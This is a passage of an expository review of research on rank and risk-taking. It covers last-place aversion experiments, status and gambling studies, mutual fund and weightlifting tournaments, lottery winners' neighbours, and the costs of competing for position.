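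Players earned no bonus for a higher place. They used screen names, sat in separate booths and knew that the computer had ranked them at random, so they had little reason to feel embarrassed about a low place.

The table shows how the lottery could change each player's rank if everyone else's balance stayed the same and a tie counted as reaching the rival's rank.

| Place | Balance | After a win | After a loss | Average change in place | Chance of falling |
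|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $3.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 | Down 1 | 25% |
| Second | $2.75 | $3.25 | $1.75 | Down 0.25 | 25% |
| Third | $2.50 | $3.00 | $1.50 | Up 0.75 | 25% |
| Fourth | $2.25 | $2.75 | $1.25 | Up 1 | 25% |
| Fifth | $2.00 | $2.50 | $1.00 | Up 1.25 | 25% |
| Last | $1.75 | $2.25 | $0.75 | Up 1.5 | 0% |

The estimates imply that players chose the lottery about 70 per cent of the time when they were last and about 57 per cent otherwise, a difference of 13.5 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval about 3 to 24). Players in the other five places gambled about equally often, and those in first and second place showed no sign of competing for the top.

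If every step in rank mattered equally, as in Robson's simplest model, gambling should have increased steadily from first place to last, as the average change in place does in the table. The flat pattern above last place is evidence against this. But when Kuziemko and colleagues adjusted for the average change in place, the last-place effect fell to 10.9 points and was significant only at the 10 per cent level. When they instead allowed for a straight-line effect of rank, it was 10.4 points (p = 0.108). The data fit a special dislike of last place better than a more general concern for rank, but they don't rule out the latter.

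The last column of the table suggests another explanation. A person who hates falling in rank by any amount has a reason to refuse the lottery in every place except last, where she cannot fall. This would produce the same pattern even if she minded being last no more than being fifth.

A second version of the game, with 12 new groups, fits this explanation less well. Balances carried over from round to round, and players in fifth place gambled about as often as those in last place, although they could still drop a place. Kuziemko and colleagues suspect that fifth-place players learned through repeated play to defend against the player below, as the leader does in Rtischev's model.

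In some rounds of this version, winning a gamble would not let the last-placed player catch the fifth-placed player unless that player also gambled. Low-ranked players did not gamble more than others in those rounds. This suggests that when they did gamble, they did so to gain or protect a place, not merely because they had little money.

### Giving money to a rival

Kuziemko and colleagues also used a game without gambling to test whether people dislike being in last place. Six players had balances of $1 to $6, and each had to give $2 from the experimenters to one of two other players, so the choice did not affect the giver's own balance. Players in second to fifth place chose between the person just above them and the person just below.

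For example, the fifth-placed player has $2. If she gives the money to the player below, who has $1, that player rises to $3 and she becomes last. If she gives it to the player above, she keeps her place, but the money goes to someone richer than she is. The common economic model of inequality aversion, by Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt, predicts that players in every place will give the money to the poorer person.

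The 42 participants gave to the lower-ranked person 75 per cent of the time. Players in the top half did so more than 80 per cent of the time, and those in fifth place less than 60 per cent. Players in fourth place were almost as reluctant to do so as those in fifth. With so few places, Kuziemko and colleagues could not tell whether players disliked being near the bottom or wanted to be in the top half, so they repeated the game with 72 people in groups of eight.

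In the larger groups, the player just below the middle was no longer reluctant to help the person below, but the second-to-last player still was. In the two games combined, second-to-last players were 9 percentage points less likely than others to give to the poorer person.

Kuziemko and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in surveys. When the American minimum wage was $7.25 an hour, most low-wage workers supported raising it, but support was significantly lower among those earning between $7.26 and $8.25, who could have ended up on the lowest legal wage after an increase. In the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey, people above the poverty line but below the median income supported redistribution less than their backgrounds would predict.

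Kuziemko and colleagues do not regard this as a definitive test, because almost nobody is last in the national income distribution. People may instead compare themselves with a smaller group, such as the workers affected by a particular policy. The surveys also measure political opinions, which people can hold for many reasons, and they contain no gambles.

In *Last word not yet spoken*, Martinangeli and Windsteiger (2020) repeated the test of preferences over other people's incomes and found no evidence of last-place aversion. When they changed the design so that players kept the same rank from round to round, players showed a distinct dislike of last place, and those in most ranks also disliked changes that reversed their position relative to someone else.

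The results may differ because people care less about a low rank when a computer will assign them a new one a minute later. If so, the effect should be stronger where ranks last, as they often do outside the laboratory. But the original experiment found the effect with temporary ranks, and the replication did not reproduce it under those conditions. The later finding therefore supports a revised claim about lasting ranks, which still needs an independent test.

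Disliking last place and disliking being overtaken predict different choices about gambles. Suppose a man ranked third of six can take a fair gamble that will move him up or down one place. If he dislikes only last place, his rank gives him no reason to accept or refuse. If he minds being overtaken more than he enjoys overtaking someone, he should refuse. Martinangeli and Windsteiger studied changes in the distribution of income, so their results do not show how often such a man would gamble.

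### Better-paid coworkers

Hill and Buss (2010), in *Risk and relative social rank*, asked whether people would give up a safe gain to do better than others. They gave 239 students 13 hypothetical choices that included other people's outcomes, and gave 95 other students similar choices without this information. In a choice between two games with money prizes, 70 per cent of the students who were told others' outcomes chose the riskier game, compared with 34 per cent of those who were not. This information significantly increased risk-taking in eight of the ten questions about monetary gains, but had no significant effect in the two about losses.

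However, some of these choices are weak evidence of a willingness to gamble. In one question, students could take a certain salary of $2,400 a month while their coworkers got $3,000. The alternative was roughly a two-thirds chance of $2,400 and a one-third chance of $2,500, with an implied 1 per cent chance of nothing, while their coworkers got $1,000. A student who wanted to earn more than her coworkers would choose the second option even if she disliked risk, because it lowers her coworkers' pay. That option also pays her slightly more on average.

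A cleaner test would keep the coworkers' salary at $2,450 in both options. The safe salary would then always leave her behind them, and the risky one would put her ahead about a third of the time. If she chose the risky salary more often than when she knew nothing about her coworkers, she would be taking a risk to get ahead.

The wording also differed between the two groups, since some control questions were plain lotteries while the comparison questions described salaries and coworkers. The loss question that Hill and Buss print as an example lists chances that add up to 111 per cent. They also accept that students may have seen earning less than their coworkers as a loss, and people often take more risks to avoid losses. The results are therefore better evidence that students prefer to be ahead of others than that they will gamble to get ahead.

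### Rivals of equal status

In *Relative status regulates risky decision making about resources in men*, Ermer, Cosmides and Tooby (2008) kept the gamble the same and changed who was supposedly watching. Students imagined that they had put $60 into a company that then went bankrupt. They could recover $20 for certain or take a one-in-three chance of recovering all $60. They believed that same-sex students from another college would watch and evaluate a video of their choice, but nobody actually recorded or evaluated them.

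Ermer and colleagues chose the other colleges from surveys of how students ranked them. At Franklin & Marshall College, for example, the supposed evaluators came from Princeton, which students considered higher in status, Swarthmore, which they considered equal, or Gettysburg, which they considered lower. Experiment 2 used students at the University of California, Santa Barbara.

| Status of the evaluators' college | Men who gambled, Experiment 1 | Men who gambled, Experiment 2 |
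|---|---|---|
| Higher | 43% | 24% |
| Equal | 79% | 64% |
| Lower | 29% | 33% |

If men gamble whenever they have not yet outranked the people around them, they should do so in front of evaluators of both higher and equal status. Ermer and colleagues instead explain the pattern with dominance theory, a biological theory of animal conflict. An animal that clearly ranks below another does best to give way, so neither risks a fight. Two animals of similar rank are more likely to fight, because each has a chance of winning.

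The evidence for this pattern comes from only 42 men in Experiment 1. The percentages correspond to 11 of 14 men who gambled in front of equals and 6 of 14 in front of evaluators of higher status. If one fewer man had gambled in front of equals, the difference would no longer have been significant (p = 0.13). If the true rates were 60 and 40 per cent, an experiment with 14 men per group would detect the difference only about one time in five, and detecting it four times in five would require nearly 100 men per group.

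The same pattern appeared in another population in Experiment 2, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But Ermer and colleagues analysed only the 64 men who saw the problem in one of the first three of six positions, partly because the effects were larger there than later. Preregistering the analysis would have required them to choose the cut-off before seeing the results.

The women's results show why a further test would be useful. In Experiment 2, the evaluators' status affected women's choices about as strongly as men's, but in an unexpected direction. Ermer and colleagues tested 78 more women, found no effect and concluded the earlier result was noise. Their follow-up with 74 men did not repeat the bankruptcy problem. It confirmed only that status did not affect a choice about gaining money or one about medical treatment.

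The two studies also differ on whether status matters for gains or for losses. Ermer and colleagues found an effect when men had lost money but not when they could gain some, and argue that a loss signals an approaching challenge from rivals. Hill and Buss found an effect for gains but not for losses, and argue that losses are too dangerous for people to worry about how rivals are doing. The findings could both be correct, because being watched by an equal is different from earning less than a coworker. However, evolutionary reasoning that can explain either pattern gives little support to either unless it also predicts when each should appear.

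Ermer and colleagues found that men took more risks only in front of evaluators of equal status. They used the low rate of gambling in front of higher-status evaluators to reject the kind of theory that Hill and Buss support. Hill and Buss inaccurately describe this earlier study as showing that men took more risks in front of evaluators of similar or higher status.

### Feeling poor

Participants in these two studies had no money at stake. In *Subjective Relative Income and Lottery Ticket Purchases*, Haisley, Mostafa and Loewenstein (2008) instead sold real lottery tickets to people waiting at a bus station in Pittsburgh. They paid 79 people $5 each to complete a survey and then asked about their income. Half saw income brackets ranging from "less than $10,000" to "more than $60,000". The other half saw brackets ranging from "less than $100,000" to "more than $1 million", so nearly everyone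 in that group had to tick the lowest. Participants could then spend their $5 on scratch tickets at $1 each.

People who saw the higher brackets bought 1.28 tickets on average, compared with 0.67 for the others. The difference was marginally significant (p < 0.09), but became significant at the 5 per cent level once Haisley and colleagues controlled for whether people regularly played the lottery. State lotteries returned about 53 cents on the dollar, so people who were made to feel poor lost an extra 29 cents on average.

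Haisley and colleagues conclude that people made to feel poor see a lottery ticket as a way to correct their low position. They would be gambling to change class, like Friedman and Savage's tenant farmer. However, people who saw the higher brackets had also just read "$1 million", which may have made them think about jackpots. An experiment could test this by mentioning large sums in a question unrelated to income.

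Haisley and colleagues propose a different motive for buying lottery tickets, based on a second experiment with 83 people. Before selling the tickets, they asked some participants whether rich, middle-class or poor people were more likely to succeed in eight situations, such as becoming mayor or winning at a slot machine. These participants bought 1.31 tickets on average, compared with 0.54 for those who had answered questions about Pittsburgh. Haisley and colleagues suggest that the questions reminded poorer people that a lottery gives everyone the same chance.

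A person with this motive would buy a ticket because she thinks other routes to wealth are unfair, and she might not care about rank. The questions also mentioned a slot machine and finding $100 on the ground, either of which could make gambling more appealing. To check their explanation, Haisley and colleagues tested whether people bought more tickets if they thought slot machines treated everyone equally but promotions favoured richer people. These people did buy more, but not significantly more (p = 0.11).

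### Small stakes and cheap places

The experiments with real money involved very small sums. In Kuziemko and colleagues' lottery game, only one randomly chosen player per session received their balance from one randomly chosen round. Even in a session with a single group of six, the $1.50 difference between winning and losing would have been worth less than 3 cents per choice on average.

Players in the game could also move up in rank by winning very little, because each place was only 25 cents above the next. Outside the laboratory, a win of 50 cents would hardly change anyone's position. In Robson's equation, such small stakes almost remove the caution that comes from concave utility, while closely spaced places strengthen the concern for rank. The lottery game can therefore show that people put some value on leaving last place, but not whether they would risk a month's wages to do so.

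Most of the students in the experiments by Ermer and colleagues and by Hill and Buss were 18 or 19. Evolutionary accounts often predict that young men will take the most risks, so it is reasonable to look for an effect in students. But results from American students cannot show whether the effect persists with age or appears in societies where people compete in other ways.

Kuziemko and colleagues suggest an evolutionary reason why people dislike being last. In a monogamous society with nearly equal numbers of men and women, only those at the bottom fail to marry. If 100 men compete to marry 98 women, a man ranked 99th would be able to marry if he moved up one place, while a man ranked 50th will marry either way. This could explain why the last-placed player gambles and those near the top do not. The argument would not apply where a few men had many wives, because high ranks would matter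 much more.

Like the aversion to shared risk, the dislike may be inborn or learned. Kuziemko and colleagues mention that people often describe being "picked last in gym class" as a child's worst fear, but children could learn that fear from gym class itself. Experiments in societies without school sports or graded classes would help separate the two explanations, especially if ranks lasted and the stakes were large enough to matter.

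## Field studies of fund managers, athletes and lottery buyers

Fund managers and professional athletes compete for large rewards that usually depend on rank. Researchers can therefore use data on their choices to test the contest models, but not to show whether anyone wants rank for its own sake. They also have to separate the effect of being ahead from the effects of skill and of earlier risks that paid off.

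### Mutual funds at midyear

Mutual fund companies typically charge a fixed percentage of the money invested, and a manager's pay tends to rise with the fund's size. Investors put much more new money into the year's best funds than into the rest. Suppose a fund in the top fifth attracts new money worth 30 per cent of its assets, and every other fund attracts 5 per cent. A manager who is well outside the top fifth in June loses little by falling further but gains a lot by reaching it by the end of the year.

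Chevalier and Ellison (1995), in *Risk Taking by Mutual Funds as a Response to Incentives*, estimated how the flow of new money into funds depended on their performance between 1982 and 1992. They then compared the shares that funds held in September and December, and found that managers had changed their funds' risk in line with the incentives this created. They measured risk by how widely a fund's return was expected to differ from a benchmark.

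In *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996) studied 334 growth funds from 1976 to 1991. For each fund, they divided the volatility (standard deviation) of returns late in the year by the volatility earlier in the year. Funds that trailed at midyear raised their volatility more than funds that led. According to strategy+business, the pattern was much stronger in the last few years of the data.

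Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that the pattern disappeared in daily returns. A volatility estimate based on the six monthly returns in half a year is typically off by about 30 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for one based on 126 daily returns.

Busse traces the conflicting results to a bias in the monthly estimates. The bias arises because a fund's returns on consecutive days are correlated, so a change in that correlation can look like a change in risk. If the correlation is 0.2 and fades steadily over the following days, monthly returns are about 21 per cent more volatile than they would be if daily returns were uncorrelated, even though the daily swings are the same size.

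Even daily returns do not show whether a manager intended to take more risk, because a fund becomes more volatile when the shares it holds do, whether or not the manager has traded. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2008), in *Employment Risk, Compensation Incentives and Managerial Risk Taking*, therefore calculated how risky each fund's holdings in the second half of the year would have been if each share had stayed as volatile as in the first half. Managers counted as taking more risk if they moved into shares that had already been volatile, but not if the shares they kept became more volatile.

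They argue that the results are mixed because managers also fear dismissal. When the market is rising, funds attract a lot of new money and few managers lose their jobs, so a trailing manager is freer to gamble. When the market is falling, there is little new money to win, and companies close weak funds and dismiss their managers.

Kempf and colleagues tested this on 18,924 yearly observations of American funds from 1980 to 2003. Trailing managers raised their risk more than leading ones in years when the market was up at midyear, and less in years when it was down. In the down years, the best funds raised their risk more than the worst funds did, by about a tenth of the average risk level. The results were significant in the predicted direction in 17 of the 24 years, and significant in the opposite direction in one. Pooling all the years made the two effects cancel out, so rank seemed not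 to matter.

This could also explain why Brown and colleagues found no effect between 1980 and 1985 but a clear one between 1986 and 1991. The market was down at midyear in two of the first six years and in none of the last six.

The same pattern could also appear if funds drifted back to their usual level of risk. Cautious funds tend to trail in a rising market and would then become riskier, while bold funds tend to trail in a falling market and would then become safer. Kempf and colleagues still found the pattern after adjusting for cases where a fund's shares had turned out more or less volatile than expected. The adjustment does not cover managers who deliberately held unusually safe shares for six months and then returned to their usual level of risk.

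Comparing losers with winners also doesn't show which of them changed their risk-taking. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024) argue in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* that it should be the leader, because in their model several funds compete for one prize and all the others already take as much risk as possible.

Playing safe improves a leader's chance of finishing first only if the lead is large. Suppose a fund leads two level rivals, and each rival's remaining return has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. With a lead of 2 points, the leader wins 34 per cent of the time by taking no risk and 39 per cent by taking as much as the rivals, because at least one of the two rivals is quite likely to make up 2 points. With a lead of 10 points, the leader wins 71 per cent of the time by taking no risk and 63 per cent by matching the rivals' risk.

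Chen and colleagues used daily returns from 1999 to 2022 to compare funds at the top and bottom of the ranking with those in the middle. Funds in the top fifth at the end of June cut their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points relative to the middle, and funds with larger leads cut it more. But trailing funds also cut theirs, by 0.34 points. The model does not predict this, and Chen and colleagues suggest that fear of dismissal may explain it.

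*Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* reports that managers far ahead of their peers and managers far behind them were both more likely to raise their relative risk. Leaders can take more risk because their jobs are safer, while managers who already expect to be dismissed may have little to lose.

*Changes in Mutual Fund Flows and Managerial Incentives* finds that poor performers took more risk late in the year before 2000 but not afterwards. It links smaller changes in risk to a decline in the extra reward for top performance. It also finds poor performers add less risk when average performance is high, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they gamble most in rising markets.

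The fund studies give some support to the idea that managers respond to what a change in rank would bring them, which seems to vary with the market and the period. They therefore do not support a general rule that managers who are behind take more risk.

### Weightlifters and other athletes

Weightlifters must announce each weight before they attempt it, so researchers can observe their intentions directly. In *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, Genakos and Pagliero (2012) analysed 3,763 athletes at Olympic Games and at World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. Each athlete has three attempts at each of two lifts, and the best successful weight in each counts toward the total. Announcing a heavier weight is riskier because the attempt is more likely to fail but adds more to the total if it succeeds.

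The table shows how much more an athlete announced when ranked in a given place than the same athlete would have when leading the same competition. The estimates adjust for the athlete's previous attempt.

| Place before the attempt | Extra weight announced |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.40 kg |
| 3rd | 0.50 kg |
| 4th | 0.74 kg |
| 6th | 0.89 kg |
| 10th | 0.77 kg |
| 13th | 0.56 kg |

Risk-taking peaked in sixth place and then declined. Below 17th place, athletes announced about as much weight as they would have when leading. Earlier luck affects both an athlete's place and the next announcement. Estimates that account for this put the extra weight announced in sixth place at 1.8 kg or more, where 1.8 kg is half the average increase from one attempt to the next.

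The results fit the prize structure well. The largest differences between neighbouring places were between first and second, where the leader has nobody to overtake, and between third and fourth, where fourth place wins no medal. Athletes also announced 1.2 kg more when the rival above was close and the one below was far behind, and 1.2 kg less when the distances were reversed.

However, announcing a heavier weight can improve an athlete's average result. Suppose an athlete has already lifted 122 kg and would succeed at 126 kg 57 per cent of the time. Genakos and Pagliero estimate that each extra kilogram lowers the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, so the chance at 128 kg would be 54.6 per cent. Announcing 128 kg instead of 126 kg would raise the average improvement from 2.3 to 3.3 kg. The same change would lower the average result of an athlete with no successful lift yet.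 Some of the difference between places may therefore reflect how much each athlete has already lifted.

Leaders were also less likely to succeed. An athlete was at least 10 percentage points more likely to complete a lift of the same weight when in sixth place than when leading, and tiredness explained little of this effect. Genakos and Pagliero think leaders perform worse under pressure. Success rates were 13 points lower at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships, or 9 points lower among athletes who entered both kinds of competition in the same year.

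Leaders may choose lighter weights because they expect to struggle under pressure, not because they want to protect a lead. Researchers cannot tell these motives apart using the announcements alone.

This estimate also shows how much unobserved skill can distort field data. With only general adjustments for each athlete's ability, being sixth seemed to lower the chance of success by 5 percentage points. Comparing an athlete's attempts within a single competition changed this to an increase of 20 points, because it removed differences in form between competitions. Adjusting for how a successful lift improves an athlete's rank reduced the increase to between 11 and 13 points. The pattern in announcements, by contrast, had the same shape under every method.

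Team sports offer some support for the idea that competitors who are behind take more risk. Genakos and Pagliero cite a study by Christian Grund and Oliver Gürtler in which losing soccer teams were more likely to make risky substitutions. Replacing a defender with a striker makes both teams more likely to score, and a team that is already losing usually loses little by conceding another goal.

In a study that Genakos and Pagliero also cite, Charles Knoeber and Walter Thurman found that better chicken farmers had steadier results. These farmers may have been protecting their position, or steady results may be part of being good at raising chickens, so skill is harder to rule out as an explanation here.

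### Who buys lottery tickets

Haisley and colleagues cite a 1999 estimate that American households with incomes below $10,000 spent about 3 per cent of their income on lottery tickets, a larger share than richer households spent.

The larger share of income that poorer households spend on lottery tickets is weak evidence of a wish to overtake other people. A household with an income of $10,000 that spends 3 per cent of it on tickets spends $300 a year. If a household with $60,000 bought the same tickets, it would spend only 0.5 per cent, so the share would fall with income even if everyone liked lotteries equally. It is stronger evidence when poorer people spend more in dollars, but Haisley and colleagues report that only some studies find this.

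Low income also has effects that do not depend on other people's incomes, such as making it hard to save a deposit for a house. To isolate the effect of relative income, researchers would need to compare households with the same income whose neighbours earn different amounts. The bus-station experiment by Haisley and colleagues came closer to isolating it, because it made some people feel poorer without changing what they had. Seeing income brackets that made them feel poor raised people's chance of buying at least one lottery ticket by 17 to 27 percentage points, depending on the statistical adjustments.

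The experiment suggests that feeling relatively poor can lead people to buy more lottery tickets, but it does not measure how much of the difference in purchases between rich and poor households this feeling explains. Participants had also just received $5, and people often gamble more freely with a windfall. Haisley and colleagues accept that their results may apply only to windfalls.

### Inequality across countries

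Armin Falk and colleagues conducted the 76-country survey that Hopkins cites, in which people took more risks where inequality was higher. They asked 80,000 people to choose five times between the same lottery and a sure payment that varied, and to rate their own willingness to take risks.

Everyone in a country lives with the same national income distribution, so for a question about inequality the effective sample size is closer to 76, the number of countries, than to 80,000, the number of people. Countries also differ in wealth, religion, welfare provision and much else that could affect both inequality and risk-taking.

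Causation could also run the other way because, as Friedman argued, gambling creates inequality. A population that likes risk will therefore tend to become more unequal, even if nobody cares about rank. Hopkins's explanation includes this effect, so a correlation between risk-taking and inequality across countries cannot distinguish his account from a simpler one in which tastes for risk just happen to differ.

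The survey result also doesn't show who takes the extra risks in an unequal country. The risk-takers could be poor people trying to escape the bottom or rich people competing for the top.

### Who takes the most risk

The clearest evidence comes from weightlifting, where competitors a little behind the prizes take the most risk. Hopkins cites the weightlifting study as evidence against models in which people in the middle gamble most, but it gives little support to the idea that those at the back gamble most, because athletes near the bottom took no more risk than leaders.

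Those athletes may behave differently from poor lottery buyers because different gambles are available to them. A jackpot could move even the poorest household to the top, whereas a weightlifter in 20th place who adds 30 kg to the bar will fail the lift. A fund manager in last place can usually find an investment with a small chance of a very large return, but a bad result may end her career. Whether people at the bottom gamble therefore seems to depend on whether a single gamble could win them a prize and on how much they can still lose.

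These findings may not apply to people who never enter such contests. An athlete who reaches a world championship has spent years on a sport in which most competitors win nothing, and may be unusually willing to take risks. Comparing each athlete only with themselves controls for lasting differences in boldness among athletes, but it cannot show how a more cautious person would behave in sixth place.

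Selection also continues after people enter. Kempf and colleagues used a database that includes closed funds, but they could measure a change in risk only if a fund survived long enough to report its holdings in the second half of the year. If companies quickly close the funds of managers they have lost faith in, the trailing managers left in the data had safer jobs than those who dropped out, and so were freer to take risks.

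## Surveys and neighbour studies of what competition for position costs

Athletes and fund managers choose to enter contests, but many other people compete with neighbours and colleagues over houses, cars and pay. One person can rise in rank only if someone else falls, so everyone can spend time and money competing without changing the order.

Suppose two neighbours each work 40 hours a week and drive similar cars. Either could work 50 hours and buy a better car. The lost leisure would reduce that neighbour's utility by 3 units, and the better car's comfort would add 1 unit. Having the better of the two cars adds another 4 units, and having the worse one subtracts 4.

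| Her hours | His hours | Her utility | His utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 40 | 2 | −4 |
| 40 | 50 | −4 | 2 |
| 50 | 50 | −2 | −2 |

She gains 2 units by working longer whatever he does, and he faces the same choice, so both work 50 hours. Neither ends up with the better car, and each has given up ten hours of leisure a week for comfort worth a third as much. Economists call this a positional arms race.

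### Why growth may not help

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch argued that competition for position matters more as countries become richer. Growth can supply more washing machines, but not more secluded beaches or jobs at the top of organizations. Suppose 100 people apply for ten good jobs, and 20 of them have degrees. If the other 80 get degrees too, there are still only ten good jobs, and applicants may now need a second degree to stand out.

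In 1985 the economist Robert Frank argued that people spend too much on goods they value by comparison with what others have, and too little on other goods, such as leisure, savings and safety. A worker can raise her family's standing by taking a dangerous job for higher pay. If all her neighbours do the same, they all face the danger and nobody's standing rises. Workers might therefore support laws that limit hours or require safe workplaces, even if each would accept long hours or danger without such laws.

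Robert Frank (2005) also gives an evolutionary reason for the concern with position. He argues that even the worst famines left some food, which went to people with more resources than others. Those who cared most about their relative holdings would have worked hardest for high rank, and so would have survived more often. This explains why rank was useful, but not why people would have needed an inborn taste for it.

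In *Running to Keep in the Same Place*, Hopkins and Kornienko (2004) use techniques from auction theory to analyse a society in which people care about their rank in spending on one status good. For example, suppose a person's utility is the money she has left for ordinary consumption, multiplied by the share of the population she outspends on status. She then faces the same problem as a bidder in a sealed-bid auction with one rival, who weighs a better chance of winning against a smaller profit. In equilibrium, each person's spending on status equals the average income of everyone poorer than her.

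The table applies this rule to societies in which incomes are spread evenly over a range.

| Range of incomes | Her income | Share she outranks | Status spending | Money left | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 100 | 60 | 50% | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 40 to 120 | 80 | 50% | 60 | 20 | 10 |
| 40 to 120 | 60 | 25% | 50 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 20 to 100 | 40 | 25% | 30 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 40 to 80 | 50 | 25% | 45 | 5 | 1.25 |

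If everyone's income rises by 20, all but the very poorest spend the whole increase on status and are no better off. A woman whose income stays at 60 while others grow richer spends more on status and is much worse off. Hopkins and Kornienko find more generally that almost everyone spends more on status in a richer society, and that utility is lower at each income level.

They also find that the poor are worse off in a more equal society. In the last two rows, narrowing the range of incomes raises the income of someone a quarter of the way up the distribution from 40 to 50, but halves her utility. Because incomes are closer together, her rivals can overtake her more cheaply, and she has to spend more to keep her place. The example exaggerates the harm, because it makes ordinary consumption worthless to anyone without status.

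The result about equality depends on people caring only about rank. Hopkins argues in *Cardinal Sins?* that more inequality can reduce welfare at every level of income if people have "rivalrous" preferences, meaning roughly that they dislike being behind and enjoy being ahead. A government that wants to reduce competition for status therefore needs to know which comparisons people make.

### What people say they would choose

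In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published a survey of staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health. In one question, respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income and the higher position.

Answers varied by good. In the 1998 survey, physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and vacation time was the least, according to extracts in *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. In a 2005 survey by Solnick and Hemenway, health and safety were among the least positional. These answers fit Robert Frank's claim that people neglect leisure and safety when they compete.

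Grolleau and Saïd (2008), in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others?*, repeated the approach in France with mostly consistent results. Survey results differ on public goods. Solnick and Hemenway (2005) found that people made more positional choices about public goods than about private ones, but researchers generally report that people care more about relative position in houses and cars than in public goods or free time.

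The findings also differ on whether men or women care more about relative position. *Mea Culpa* quotes one finding that women care more than men about relative income and consumption, and another, by Solnick and Hemenway, that gender made no significant difference. Neither is what one would expect if concern for position came mainly from men competing for mates.

All these choices are hypothetical, and people may answer differently if they had to live with the result. A respondent may also doubt that prices would stay the same, since richer neighbours usually make houses more expensive. If so, she could choose the higher position because of what it would buy.

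The questions also don't measure how much position matters to each person. Someone willing to give up 40 per cent of her income to be ahead would still choose the $100,000, because the other option would mean giving up half. And even if people honestly prefer position, that doesn't show that they work or spend more because of it. To find out, researchers need to see what people do when someone near them becomes richer.

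### When a neighbour wins the lottery

Each week the Dutch Postcode Lottery picks a postal code at random and gives cash and a new BMW to everyone there who has bought a ticket. In *The effects of lottery prizes on winners and their neighbors* (2011), Peter Kuhn and colleagues found that among people who had not bought tickets, those who lived next door to winners had significantly higher car consumption than the others.

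The lottery chose the winners' postal codes at random, so richer areas or shared tastes cannot easily explain the difference. But the neighbours may have learned about cars from the winners, or received money from them, rather than competing with them. Manuela Angelucci and Giacomo De Giorgi studied government cash transfers and found that recipients' neighbours paid for extra consumption partly with gifts and partly by borrowing and saving less.

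Agarwal, Mikhed and Scholnick (2018), in *Peers’ Income and Financial Distress*, tested whether lottery wins harm the winners' neighbours. They matched winners in one Canadian province with bankruptcies in the same postal codes, which had a median of 13 households. They compared large wins with small ones because prize size is random among winners.

A win equal to the median annual income, about C$29,000, led to 0.03 more bankruptcies among the winner's neighbours over the next three years. This is about one extra bankruptcy for every 33 such wins, or a 6.6 per cent increase on the average of 0.455 per postal code. Gifts from winners cannot explain the increase, since gifts should have made bankruptcy less likely.

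Bankrupt neighbours of bigger winners owned more valuable houses and cars, but not more valuable furniture or other things that neighbours rarely see. They also held more in securities, no more in cash, and perhaps less in insurance and pensions. This fits the idea that some people took financial risks to keep up with the winners, although records from bankrupt households cannot show how many others took similar risks and did well.

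Lenders' behaviour could also explain part of the pattern. A house or car can serve as security for a loan, while furniture usually cannot. Larger wins increased bankrupt neighbours' secured debt but not their unsecured debt. Bankruptcies also did not rise where a bank branch was nearby. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that local lenders knew about the wins and lent more carefully.

Olivier Coibion and colleagues, however, found in 2017 that poorer people in more unequal parts of the United States received less credit, and argued that this was inconsistent with borrowing to keep up with the rich. Agarwal and colleagues reply that those areas were far larger than a Canadian postal code. The two findings may also be compatible. In the Canadian data, only neighbours with good credit scores borrowed more after a large win, so poorer people may want to keep up but be unable to borrow.

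### When colleagues' pay becomes public

In 2008 a Californian newspaper, the Sacramento Bee, put the salaries of all state employees on a searchable website. For *Inequality at Work* (2011), Card, Mas and colleagues emailed a random selection of employees at three University of California campuses about the site. The email raised the share who used it from 19 per cent to almost 50 per cent. A few days later, they surveyed all employees at the three campuses about their jobs.

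Among people who earned less than the median for their department and type of job, the email reduced satisfaction by about a tenth of a standard deviation. It raised the share who said they were very likely to look for a new job by 4.3 percentage points, an increase of about a fifth. If the email affected only the people it led to the website, the increase among them was about 15 points. The email did not make people above the median more satisfied. The effects were concentrated in the lowest-paid quarter of each department, and rank mattered more than the size of the pay gap.

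Only about one employee in five answered the survey, and the email about colleagues' salaries made people slightly less likely to respond. But a placebo email about top administrators' pay reduced responses by a similar amount, so the news about colleagues' salaries probably did not cause the drop.

A dislike of low rank is not the only possible explanation for these results. The satisfaction measure included a question about whether pay was fair, so employees may have resented their employer more than they envied their colleagues. A woman who learns that she earns less than others in the same job may also look for another job simply because she expects to find better pay. Card and colleagues note that neighbours of Dutch lottery winners did not become less happy, perhaps because nobody had treated them unfairly.

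Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2018), in *How Much Does Your Boss Make?*, measured effort as well as attitudes among 2,060 employees of a large bank in Southeast Asia. They asked employees to guess other people's salaries, then gave more accurate figures to a random selection of the employees.

| Effect of believing that others earn 10% more | Hours worked | Emails sent | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues in the same position | −9.4% | −4.3% | −7.3% |
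| Managers | +1.5% | +1.3% | +1.1% (not significant) |

In the example of the two cars, a neighbour who sees a rival get ahead works longer, but the bank's employees worked less when they learned that their colleagues earned more. The employees may have had little chance of catching up by working longer hours, whereas a neighbour can use extra pay to buy a better car. Being behind others can therefore make people less satisfied without starting an arms race. Whether a race starts depends on whether extra effort can improve their position.

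### Competing on other scales and doing useful work

One objection to the arms-race argument is that people compete in many different areas. A woman whose neighbour has a better car may take pride in her garden or her running times, so both neighbours can feel successful. *Status Pivoting* (2020) finds that people often respond to someone of higher status by displaying success in an area where they think they do better.

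People often buy things to show their success, so a second scale of status can lead to more spending. Being good at something else also doesn't help a family that loses a house near a good school to a richer family. Having several scales therefore reduces the harm of competition most when losing on one of them hurts only a person's pride.

Competition can also benefit other people. If the two neighbours were nurses, the extra 20 hours of care might benefit their patients by more than the 4 units of utility the neighbours lost between them. Scientists who race for credit may make a discovery sooner, although they may also duplicate each other's work.

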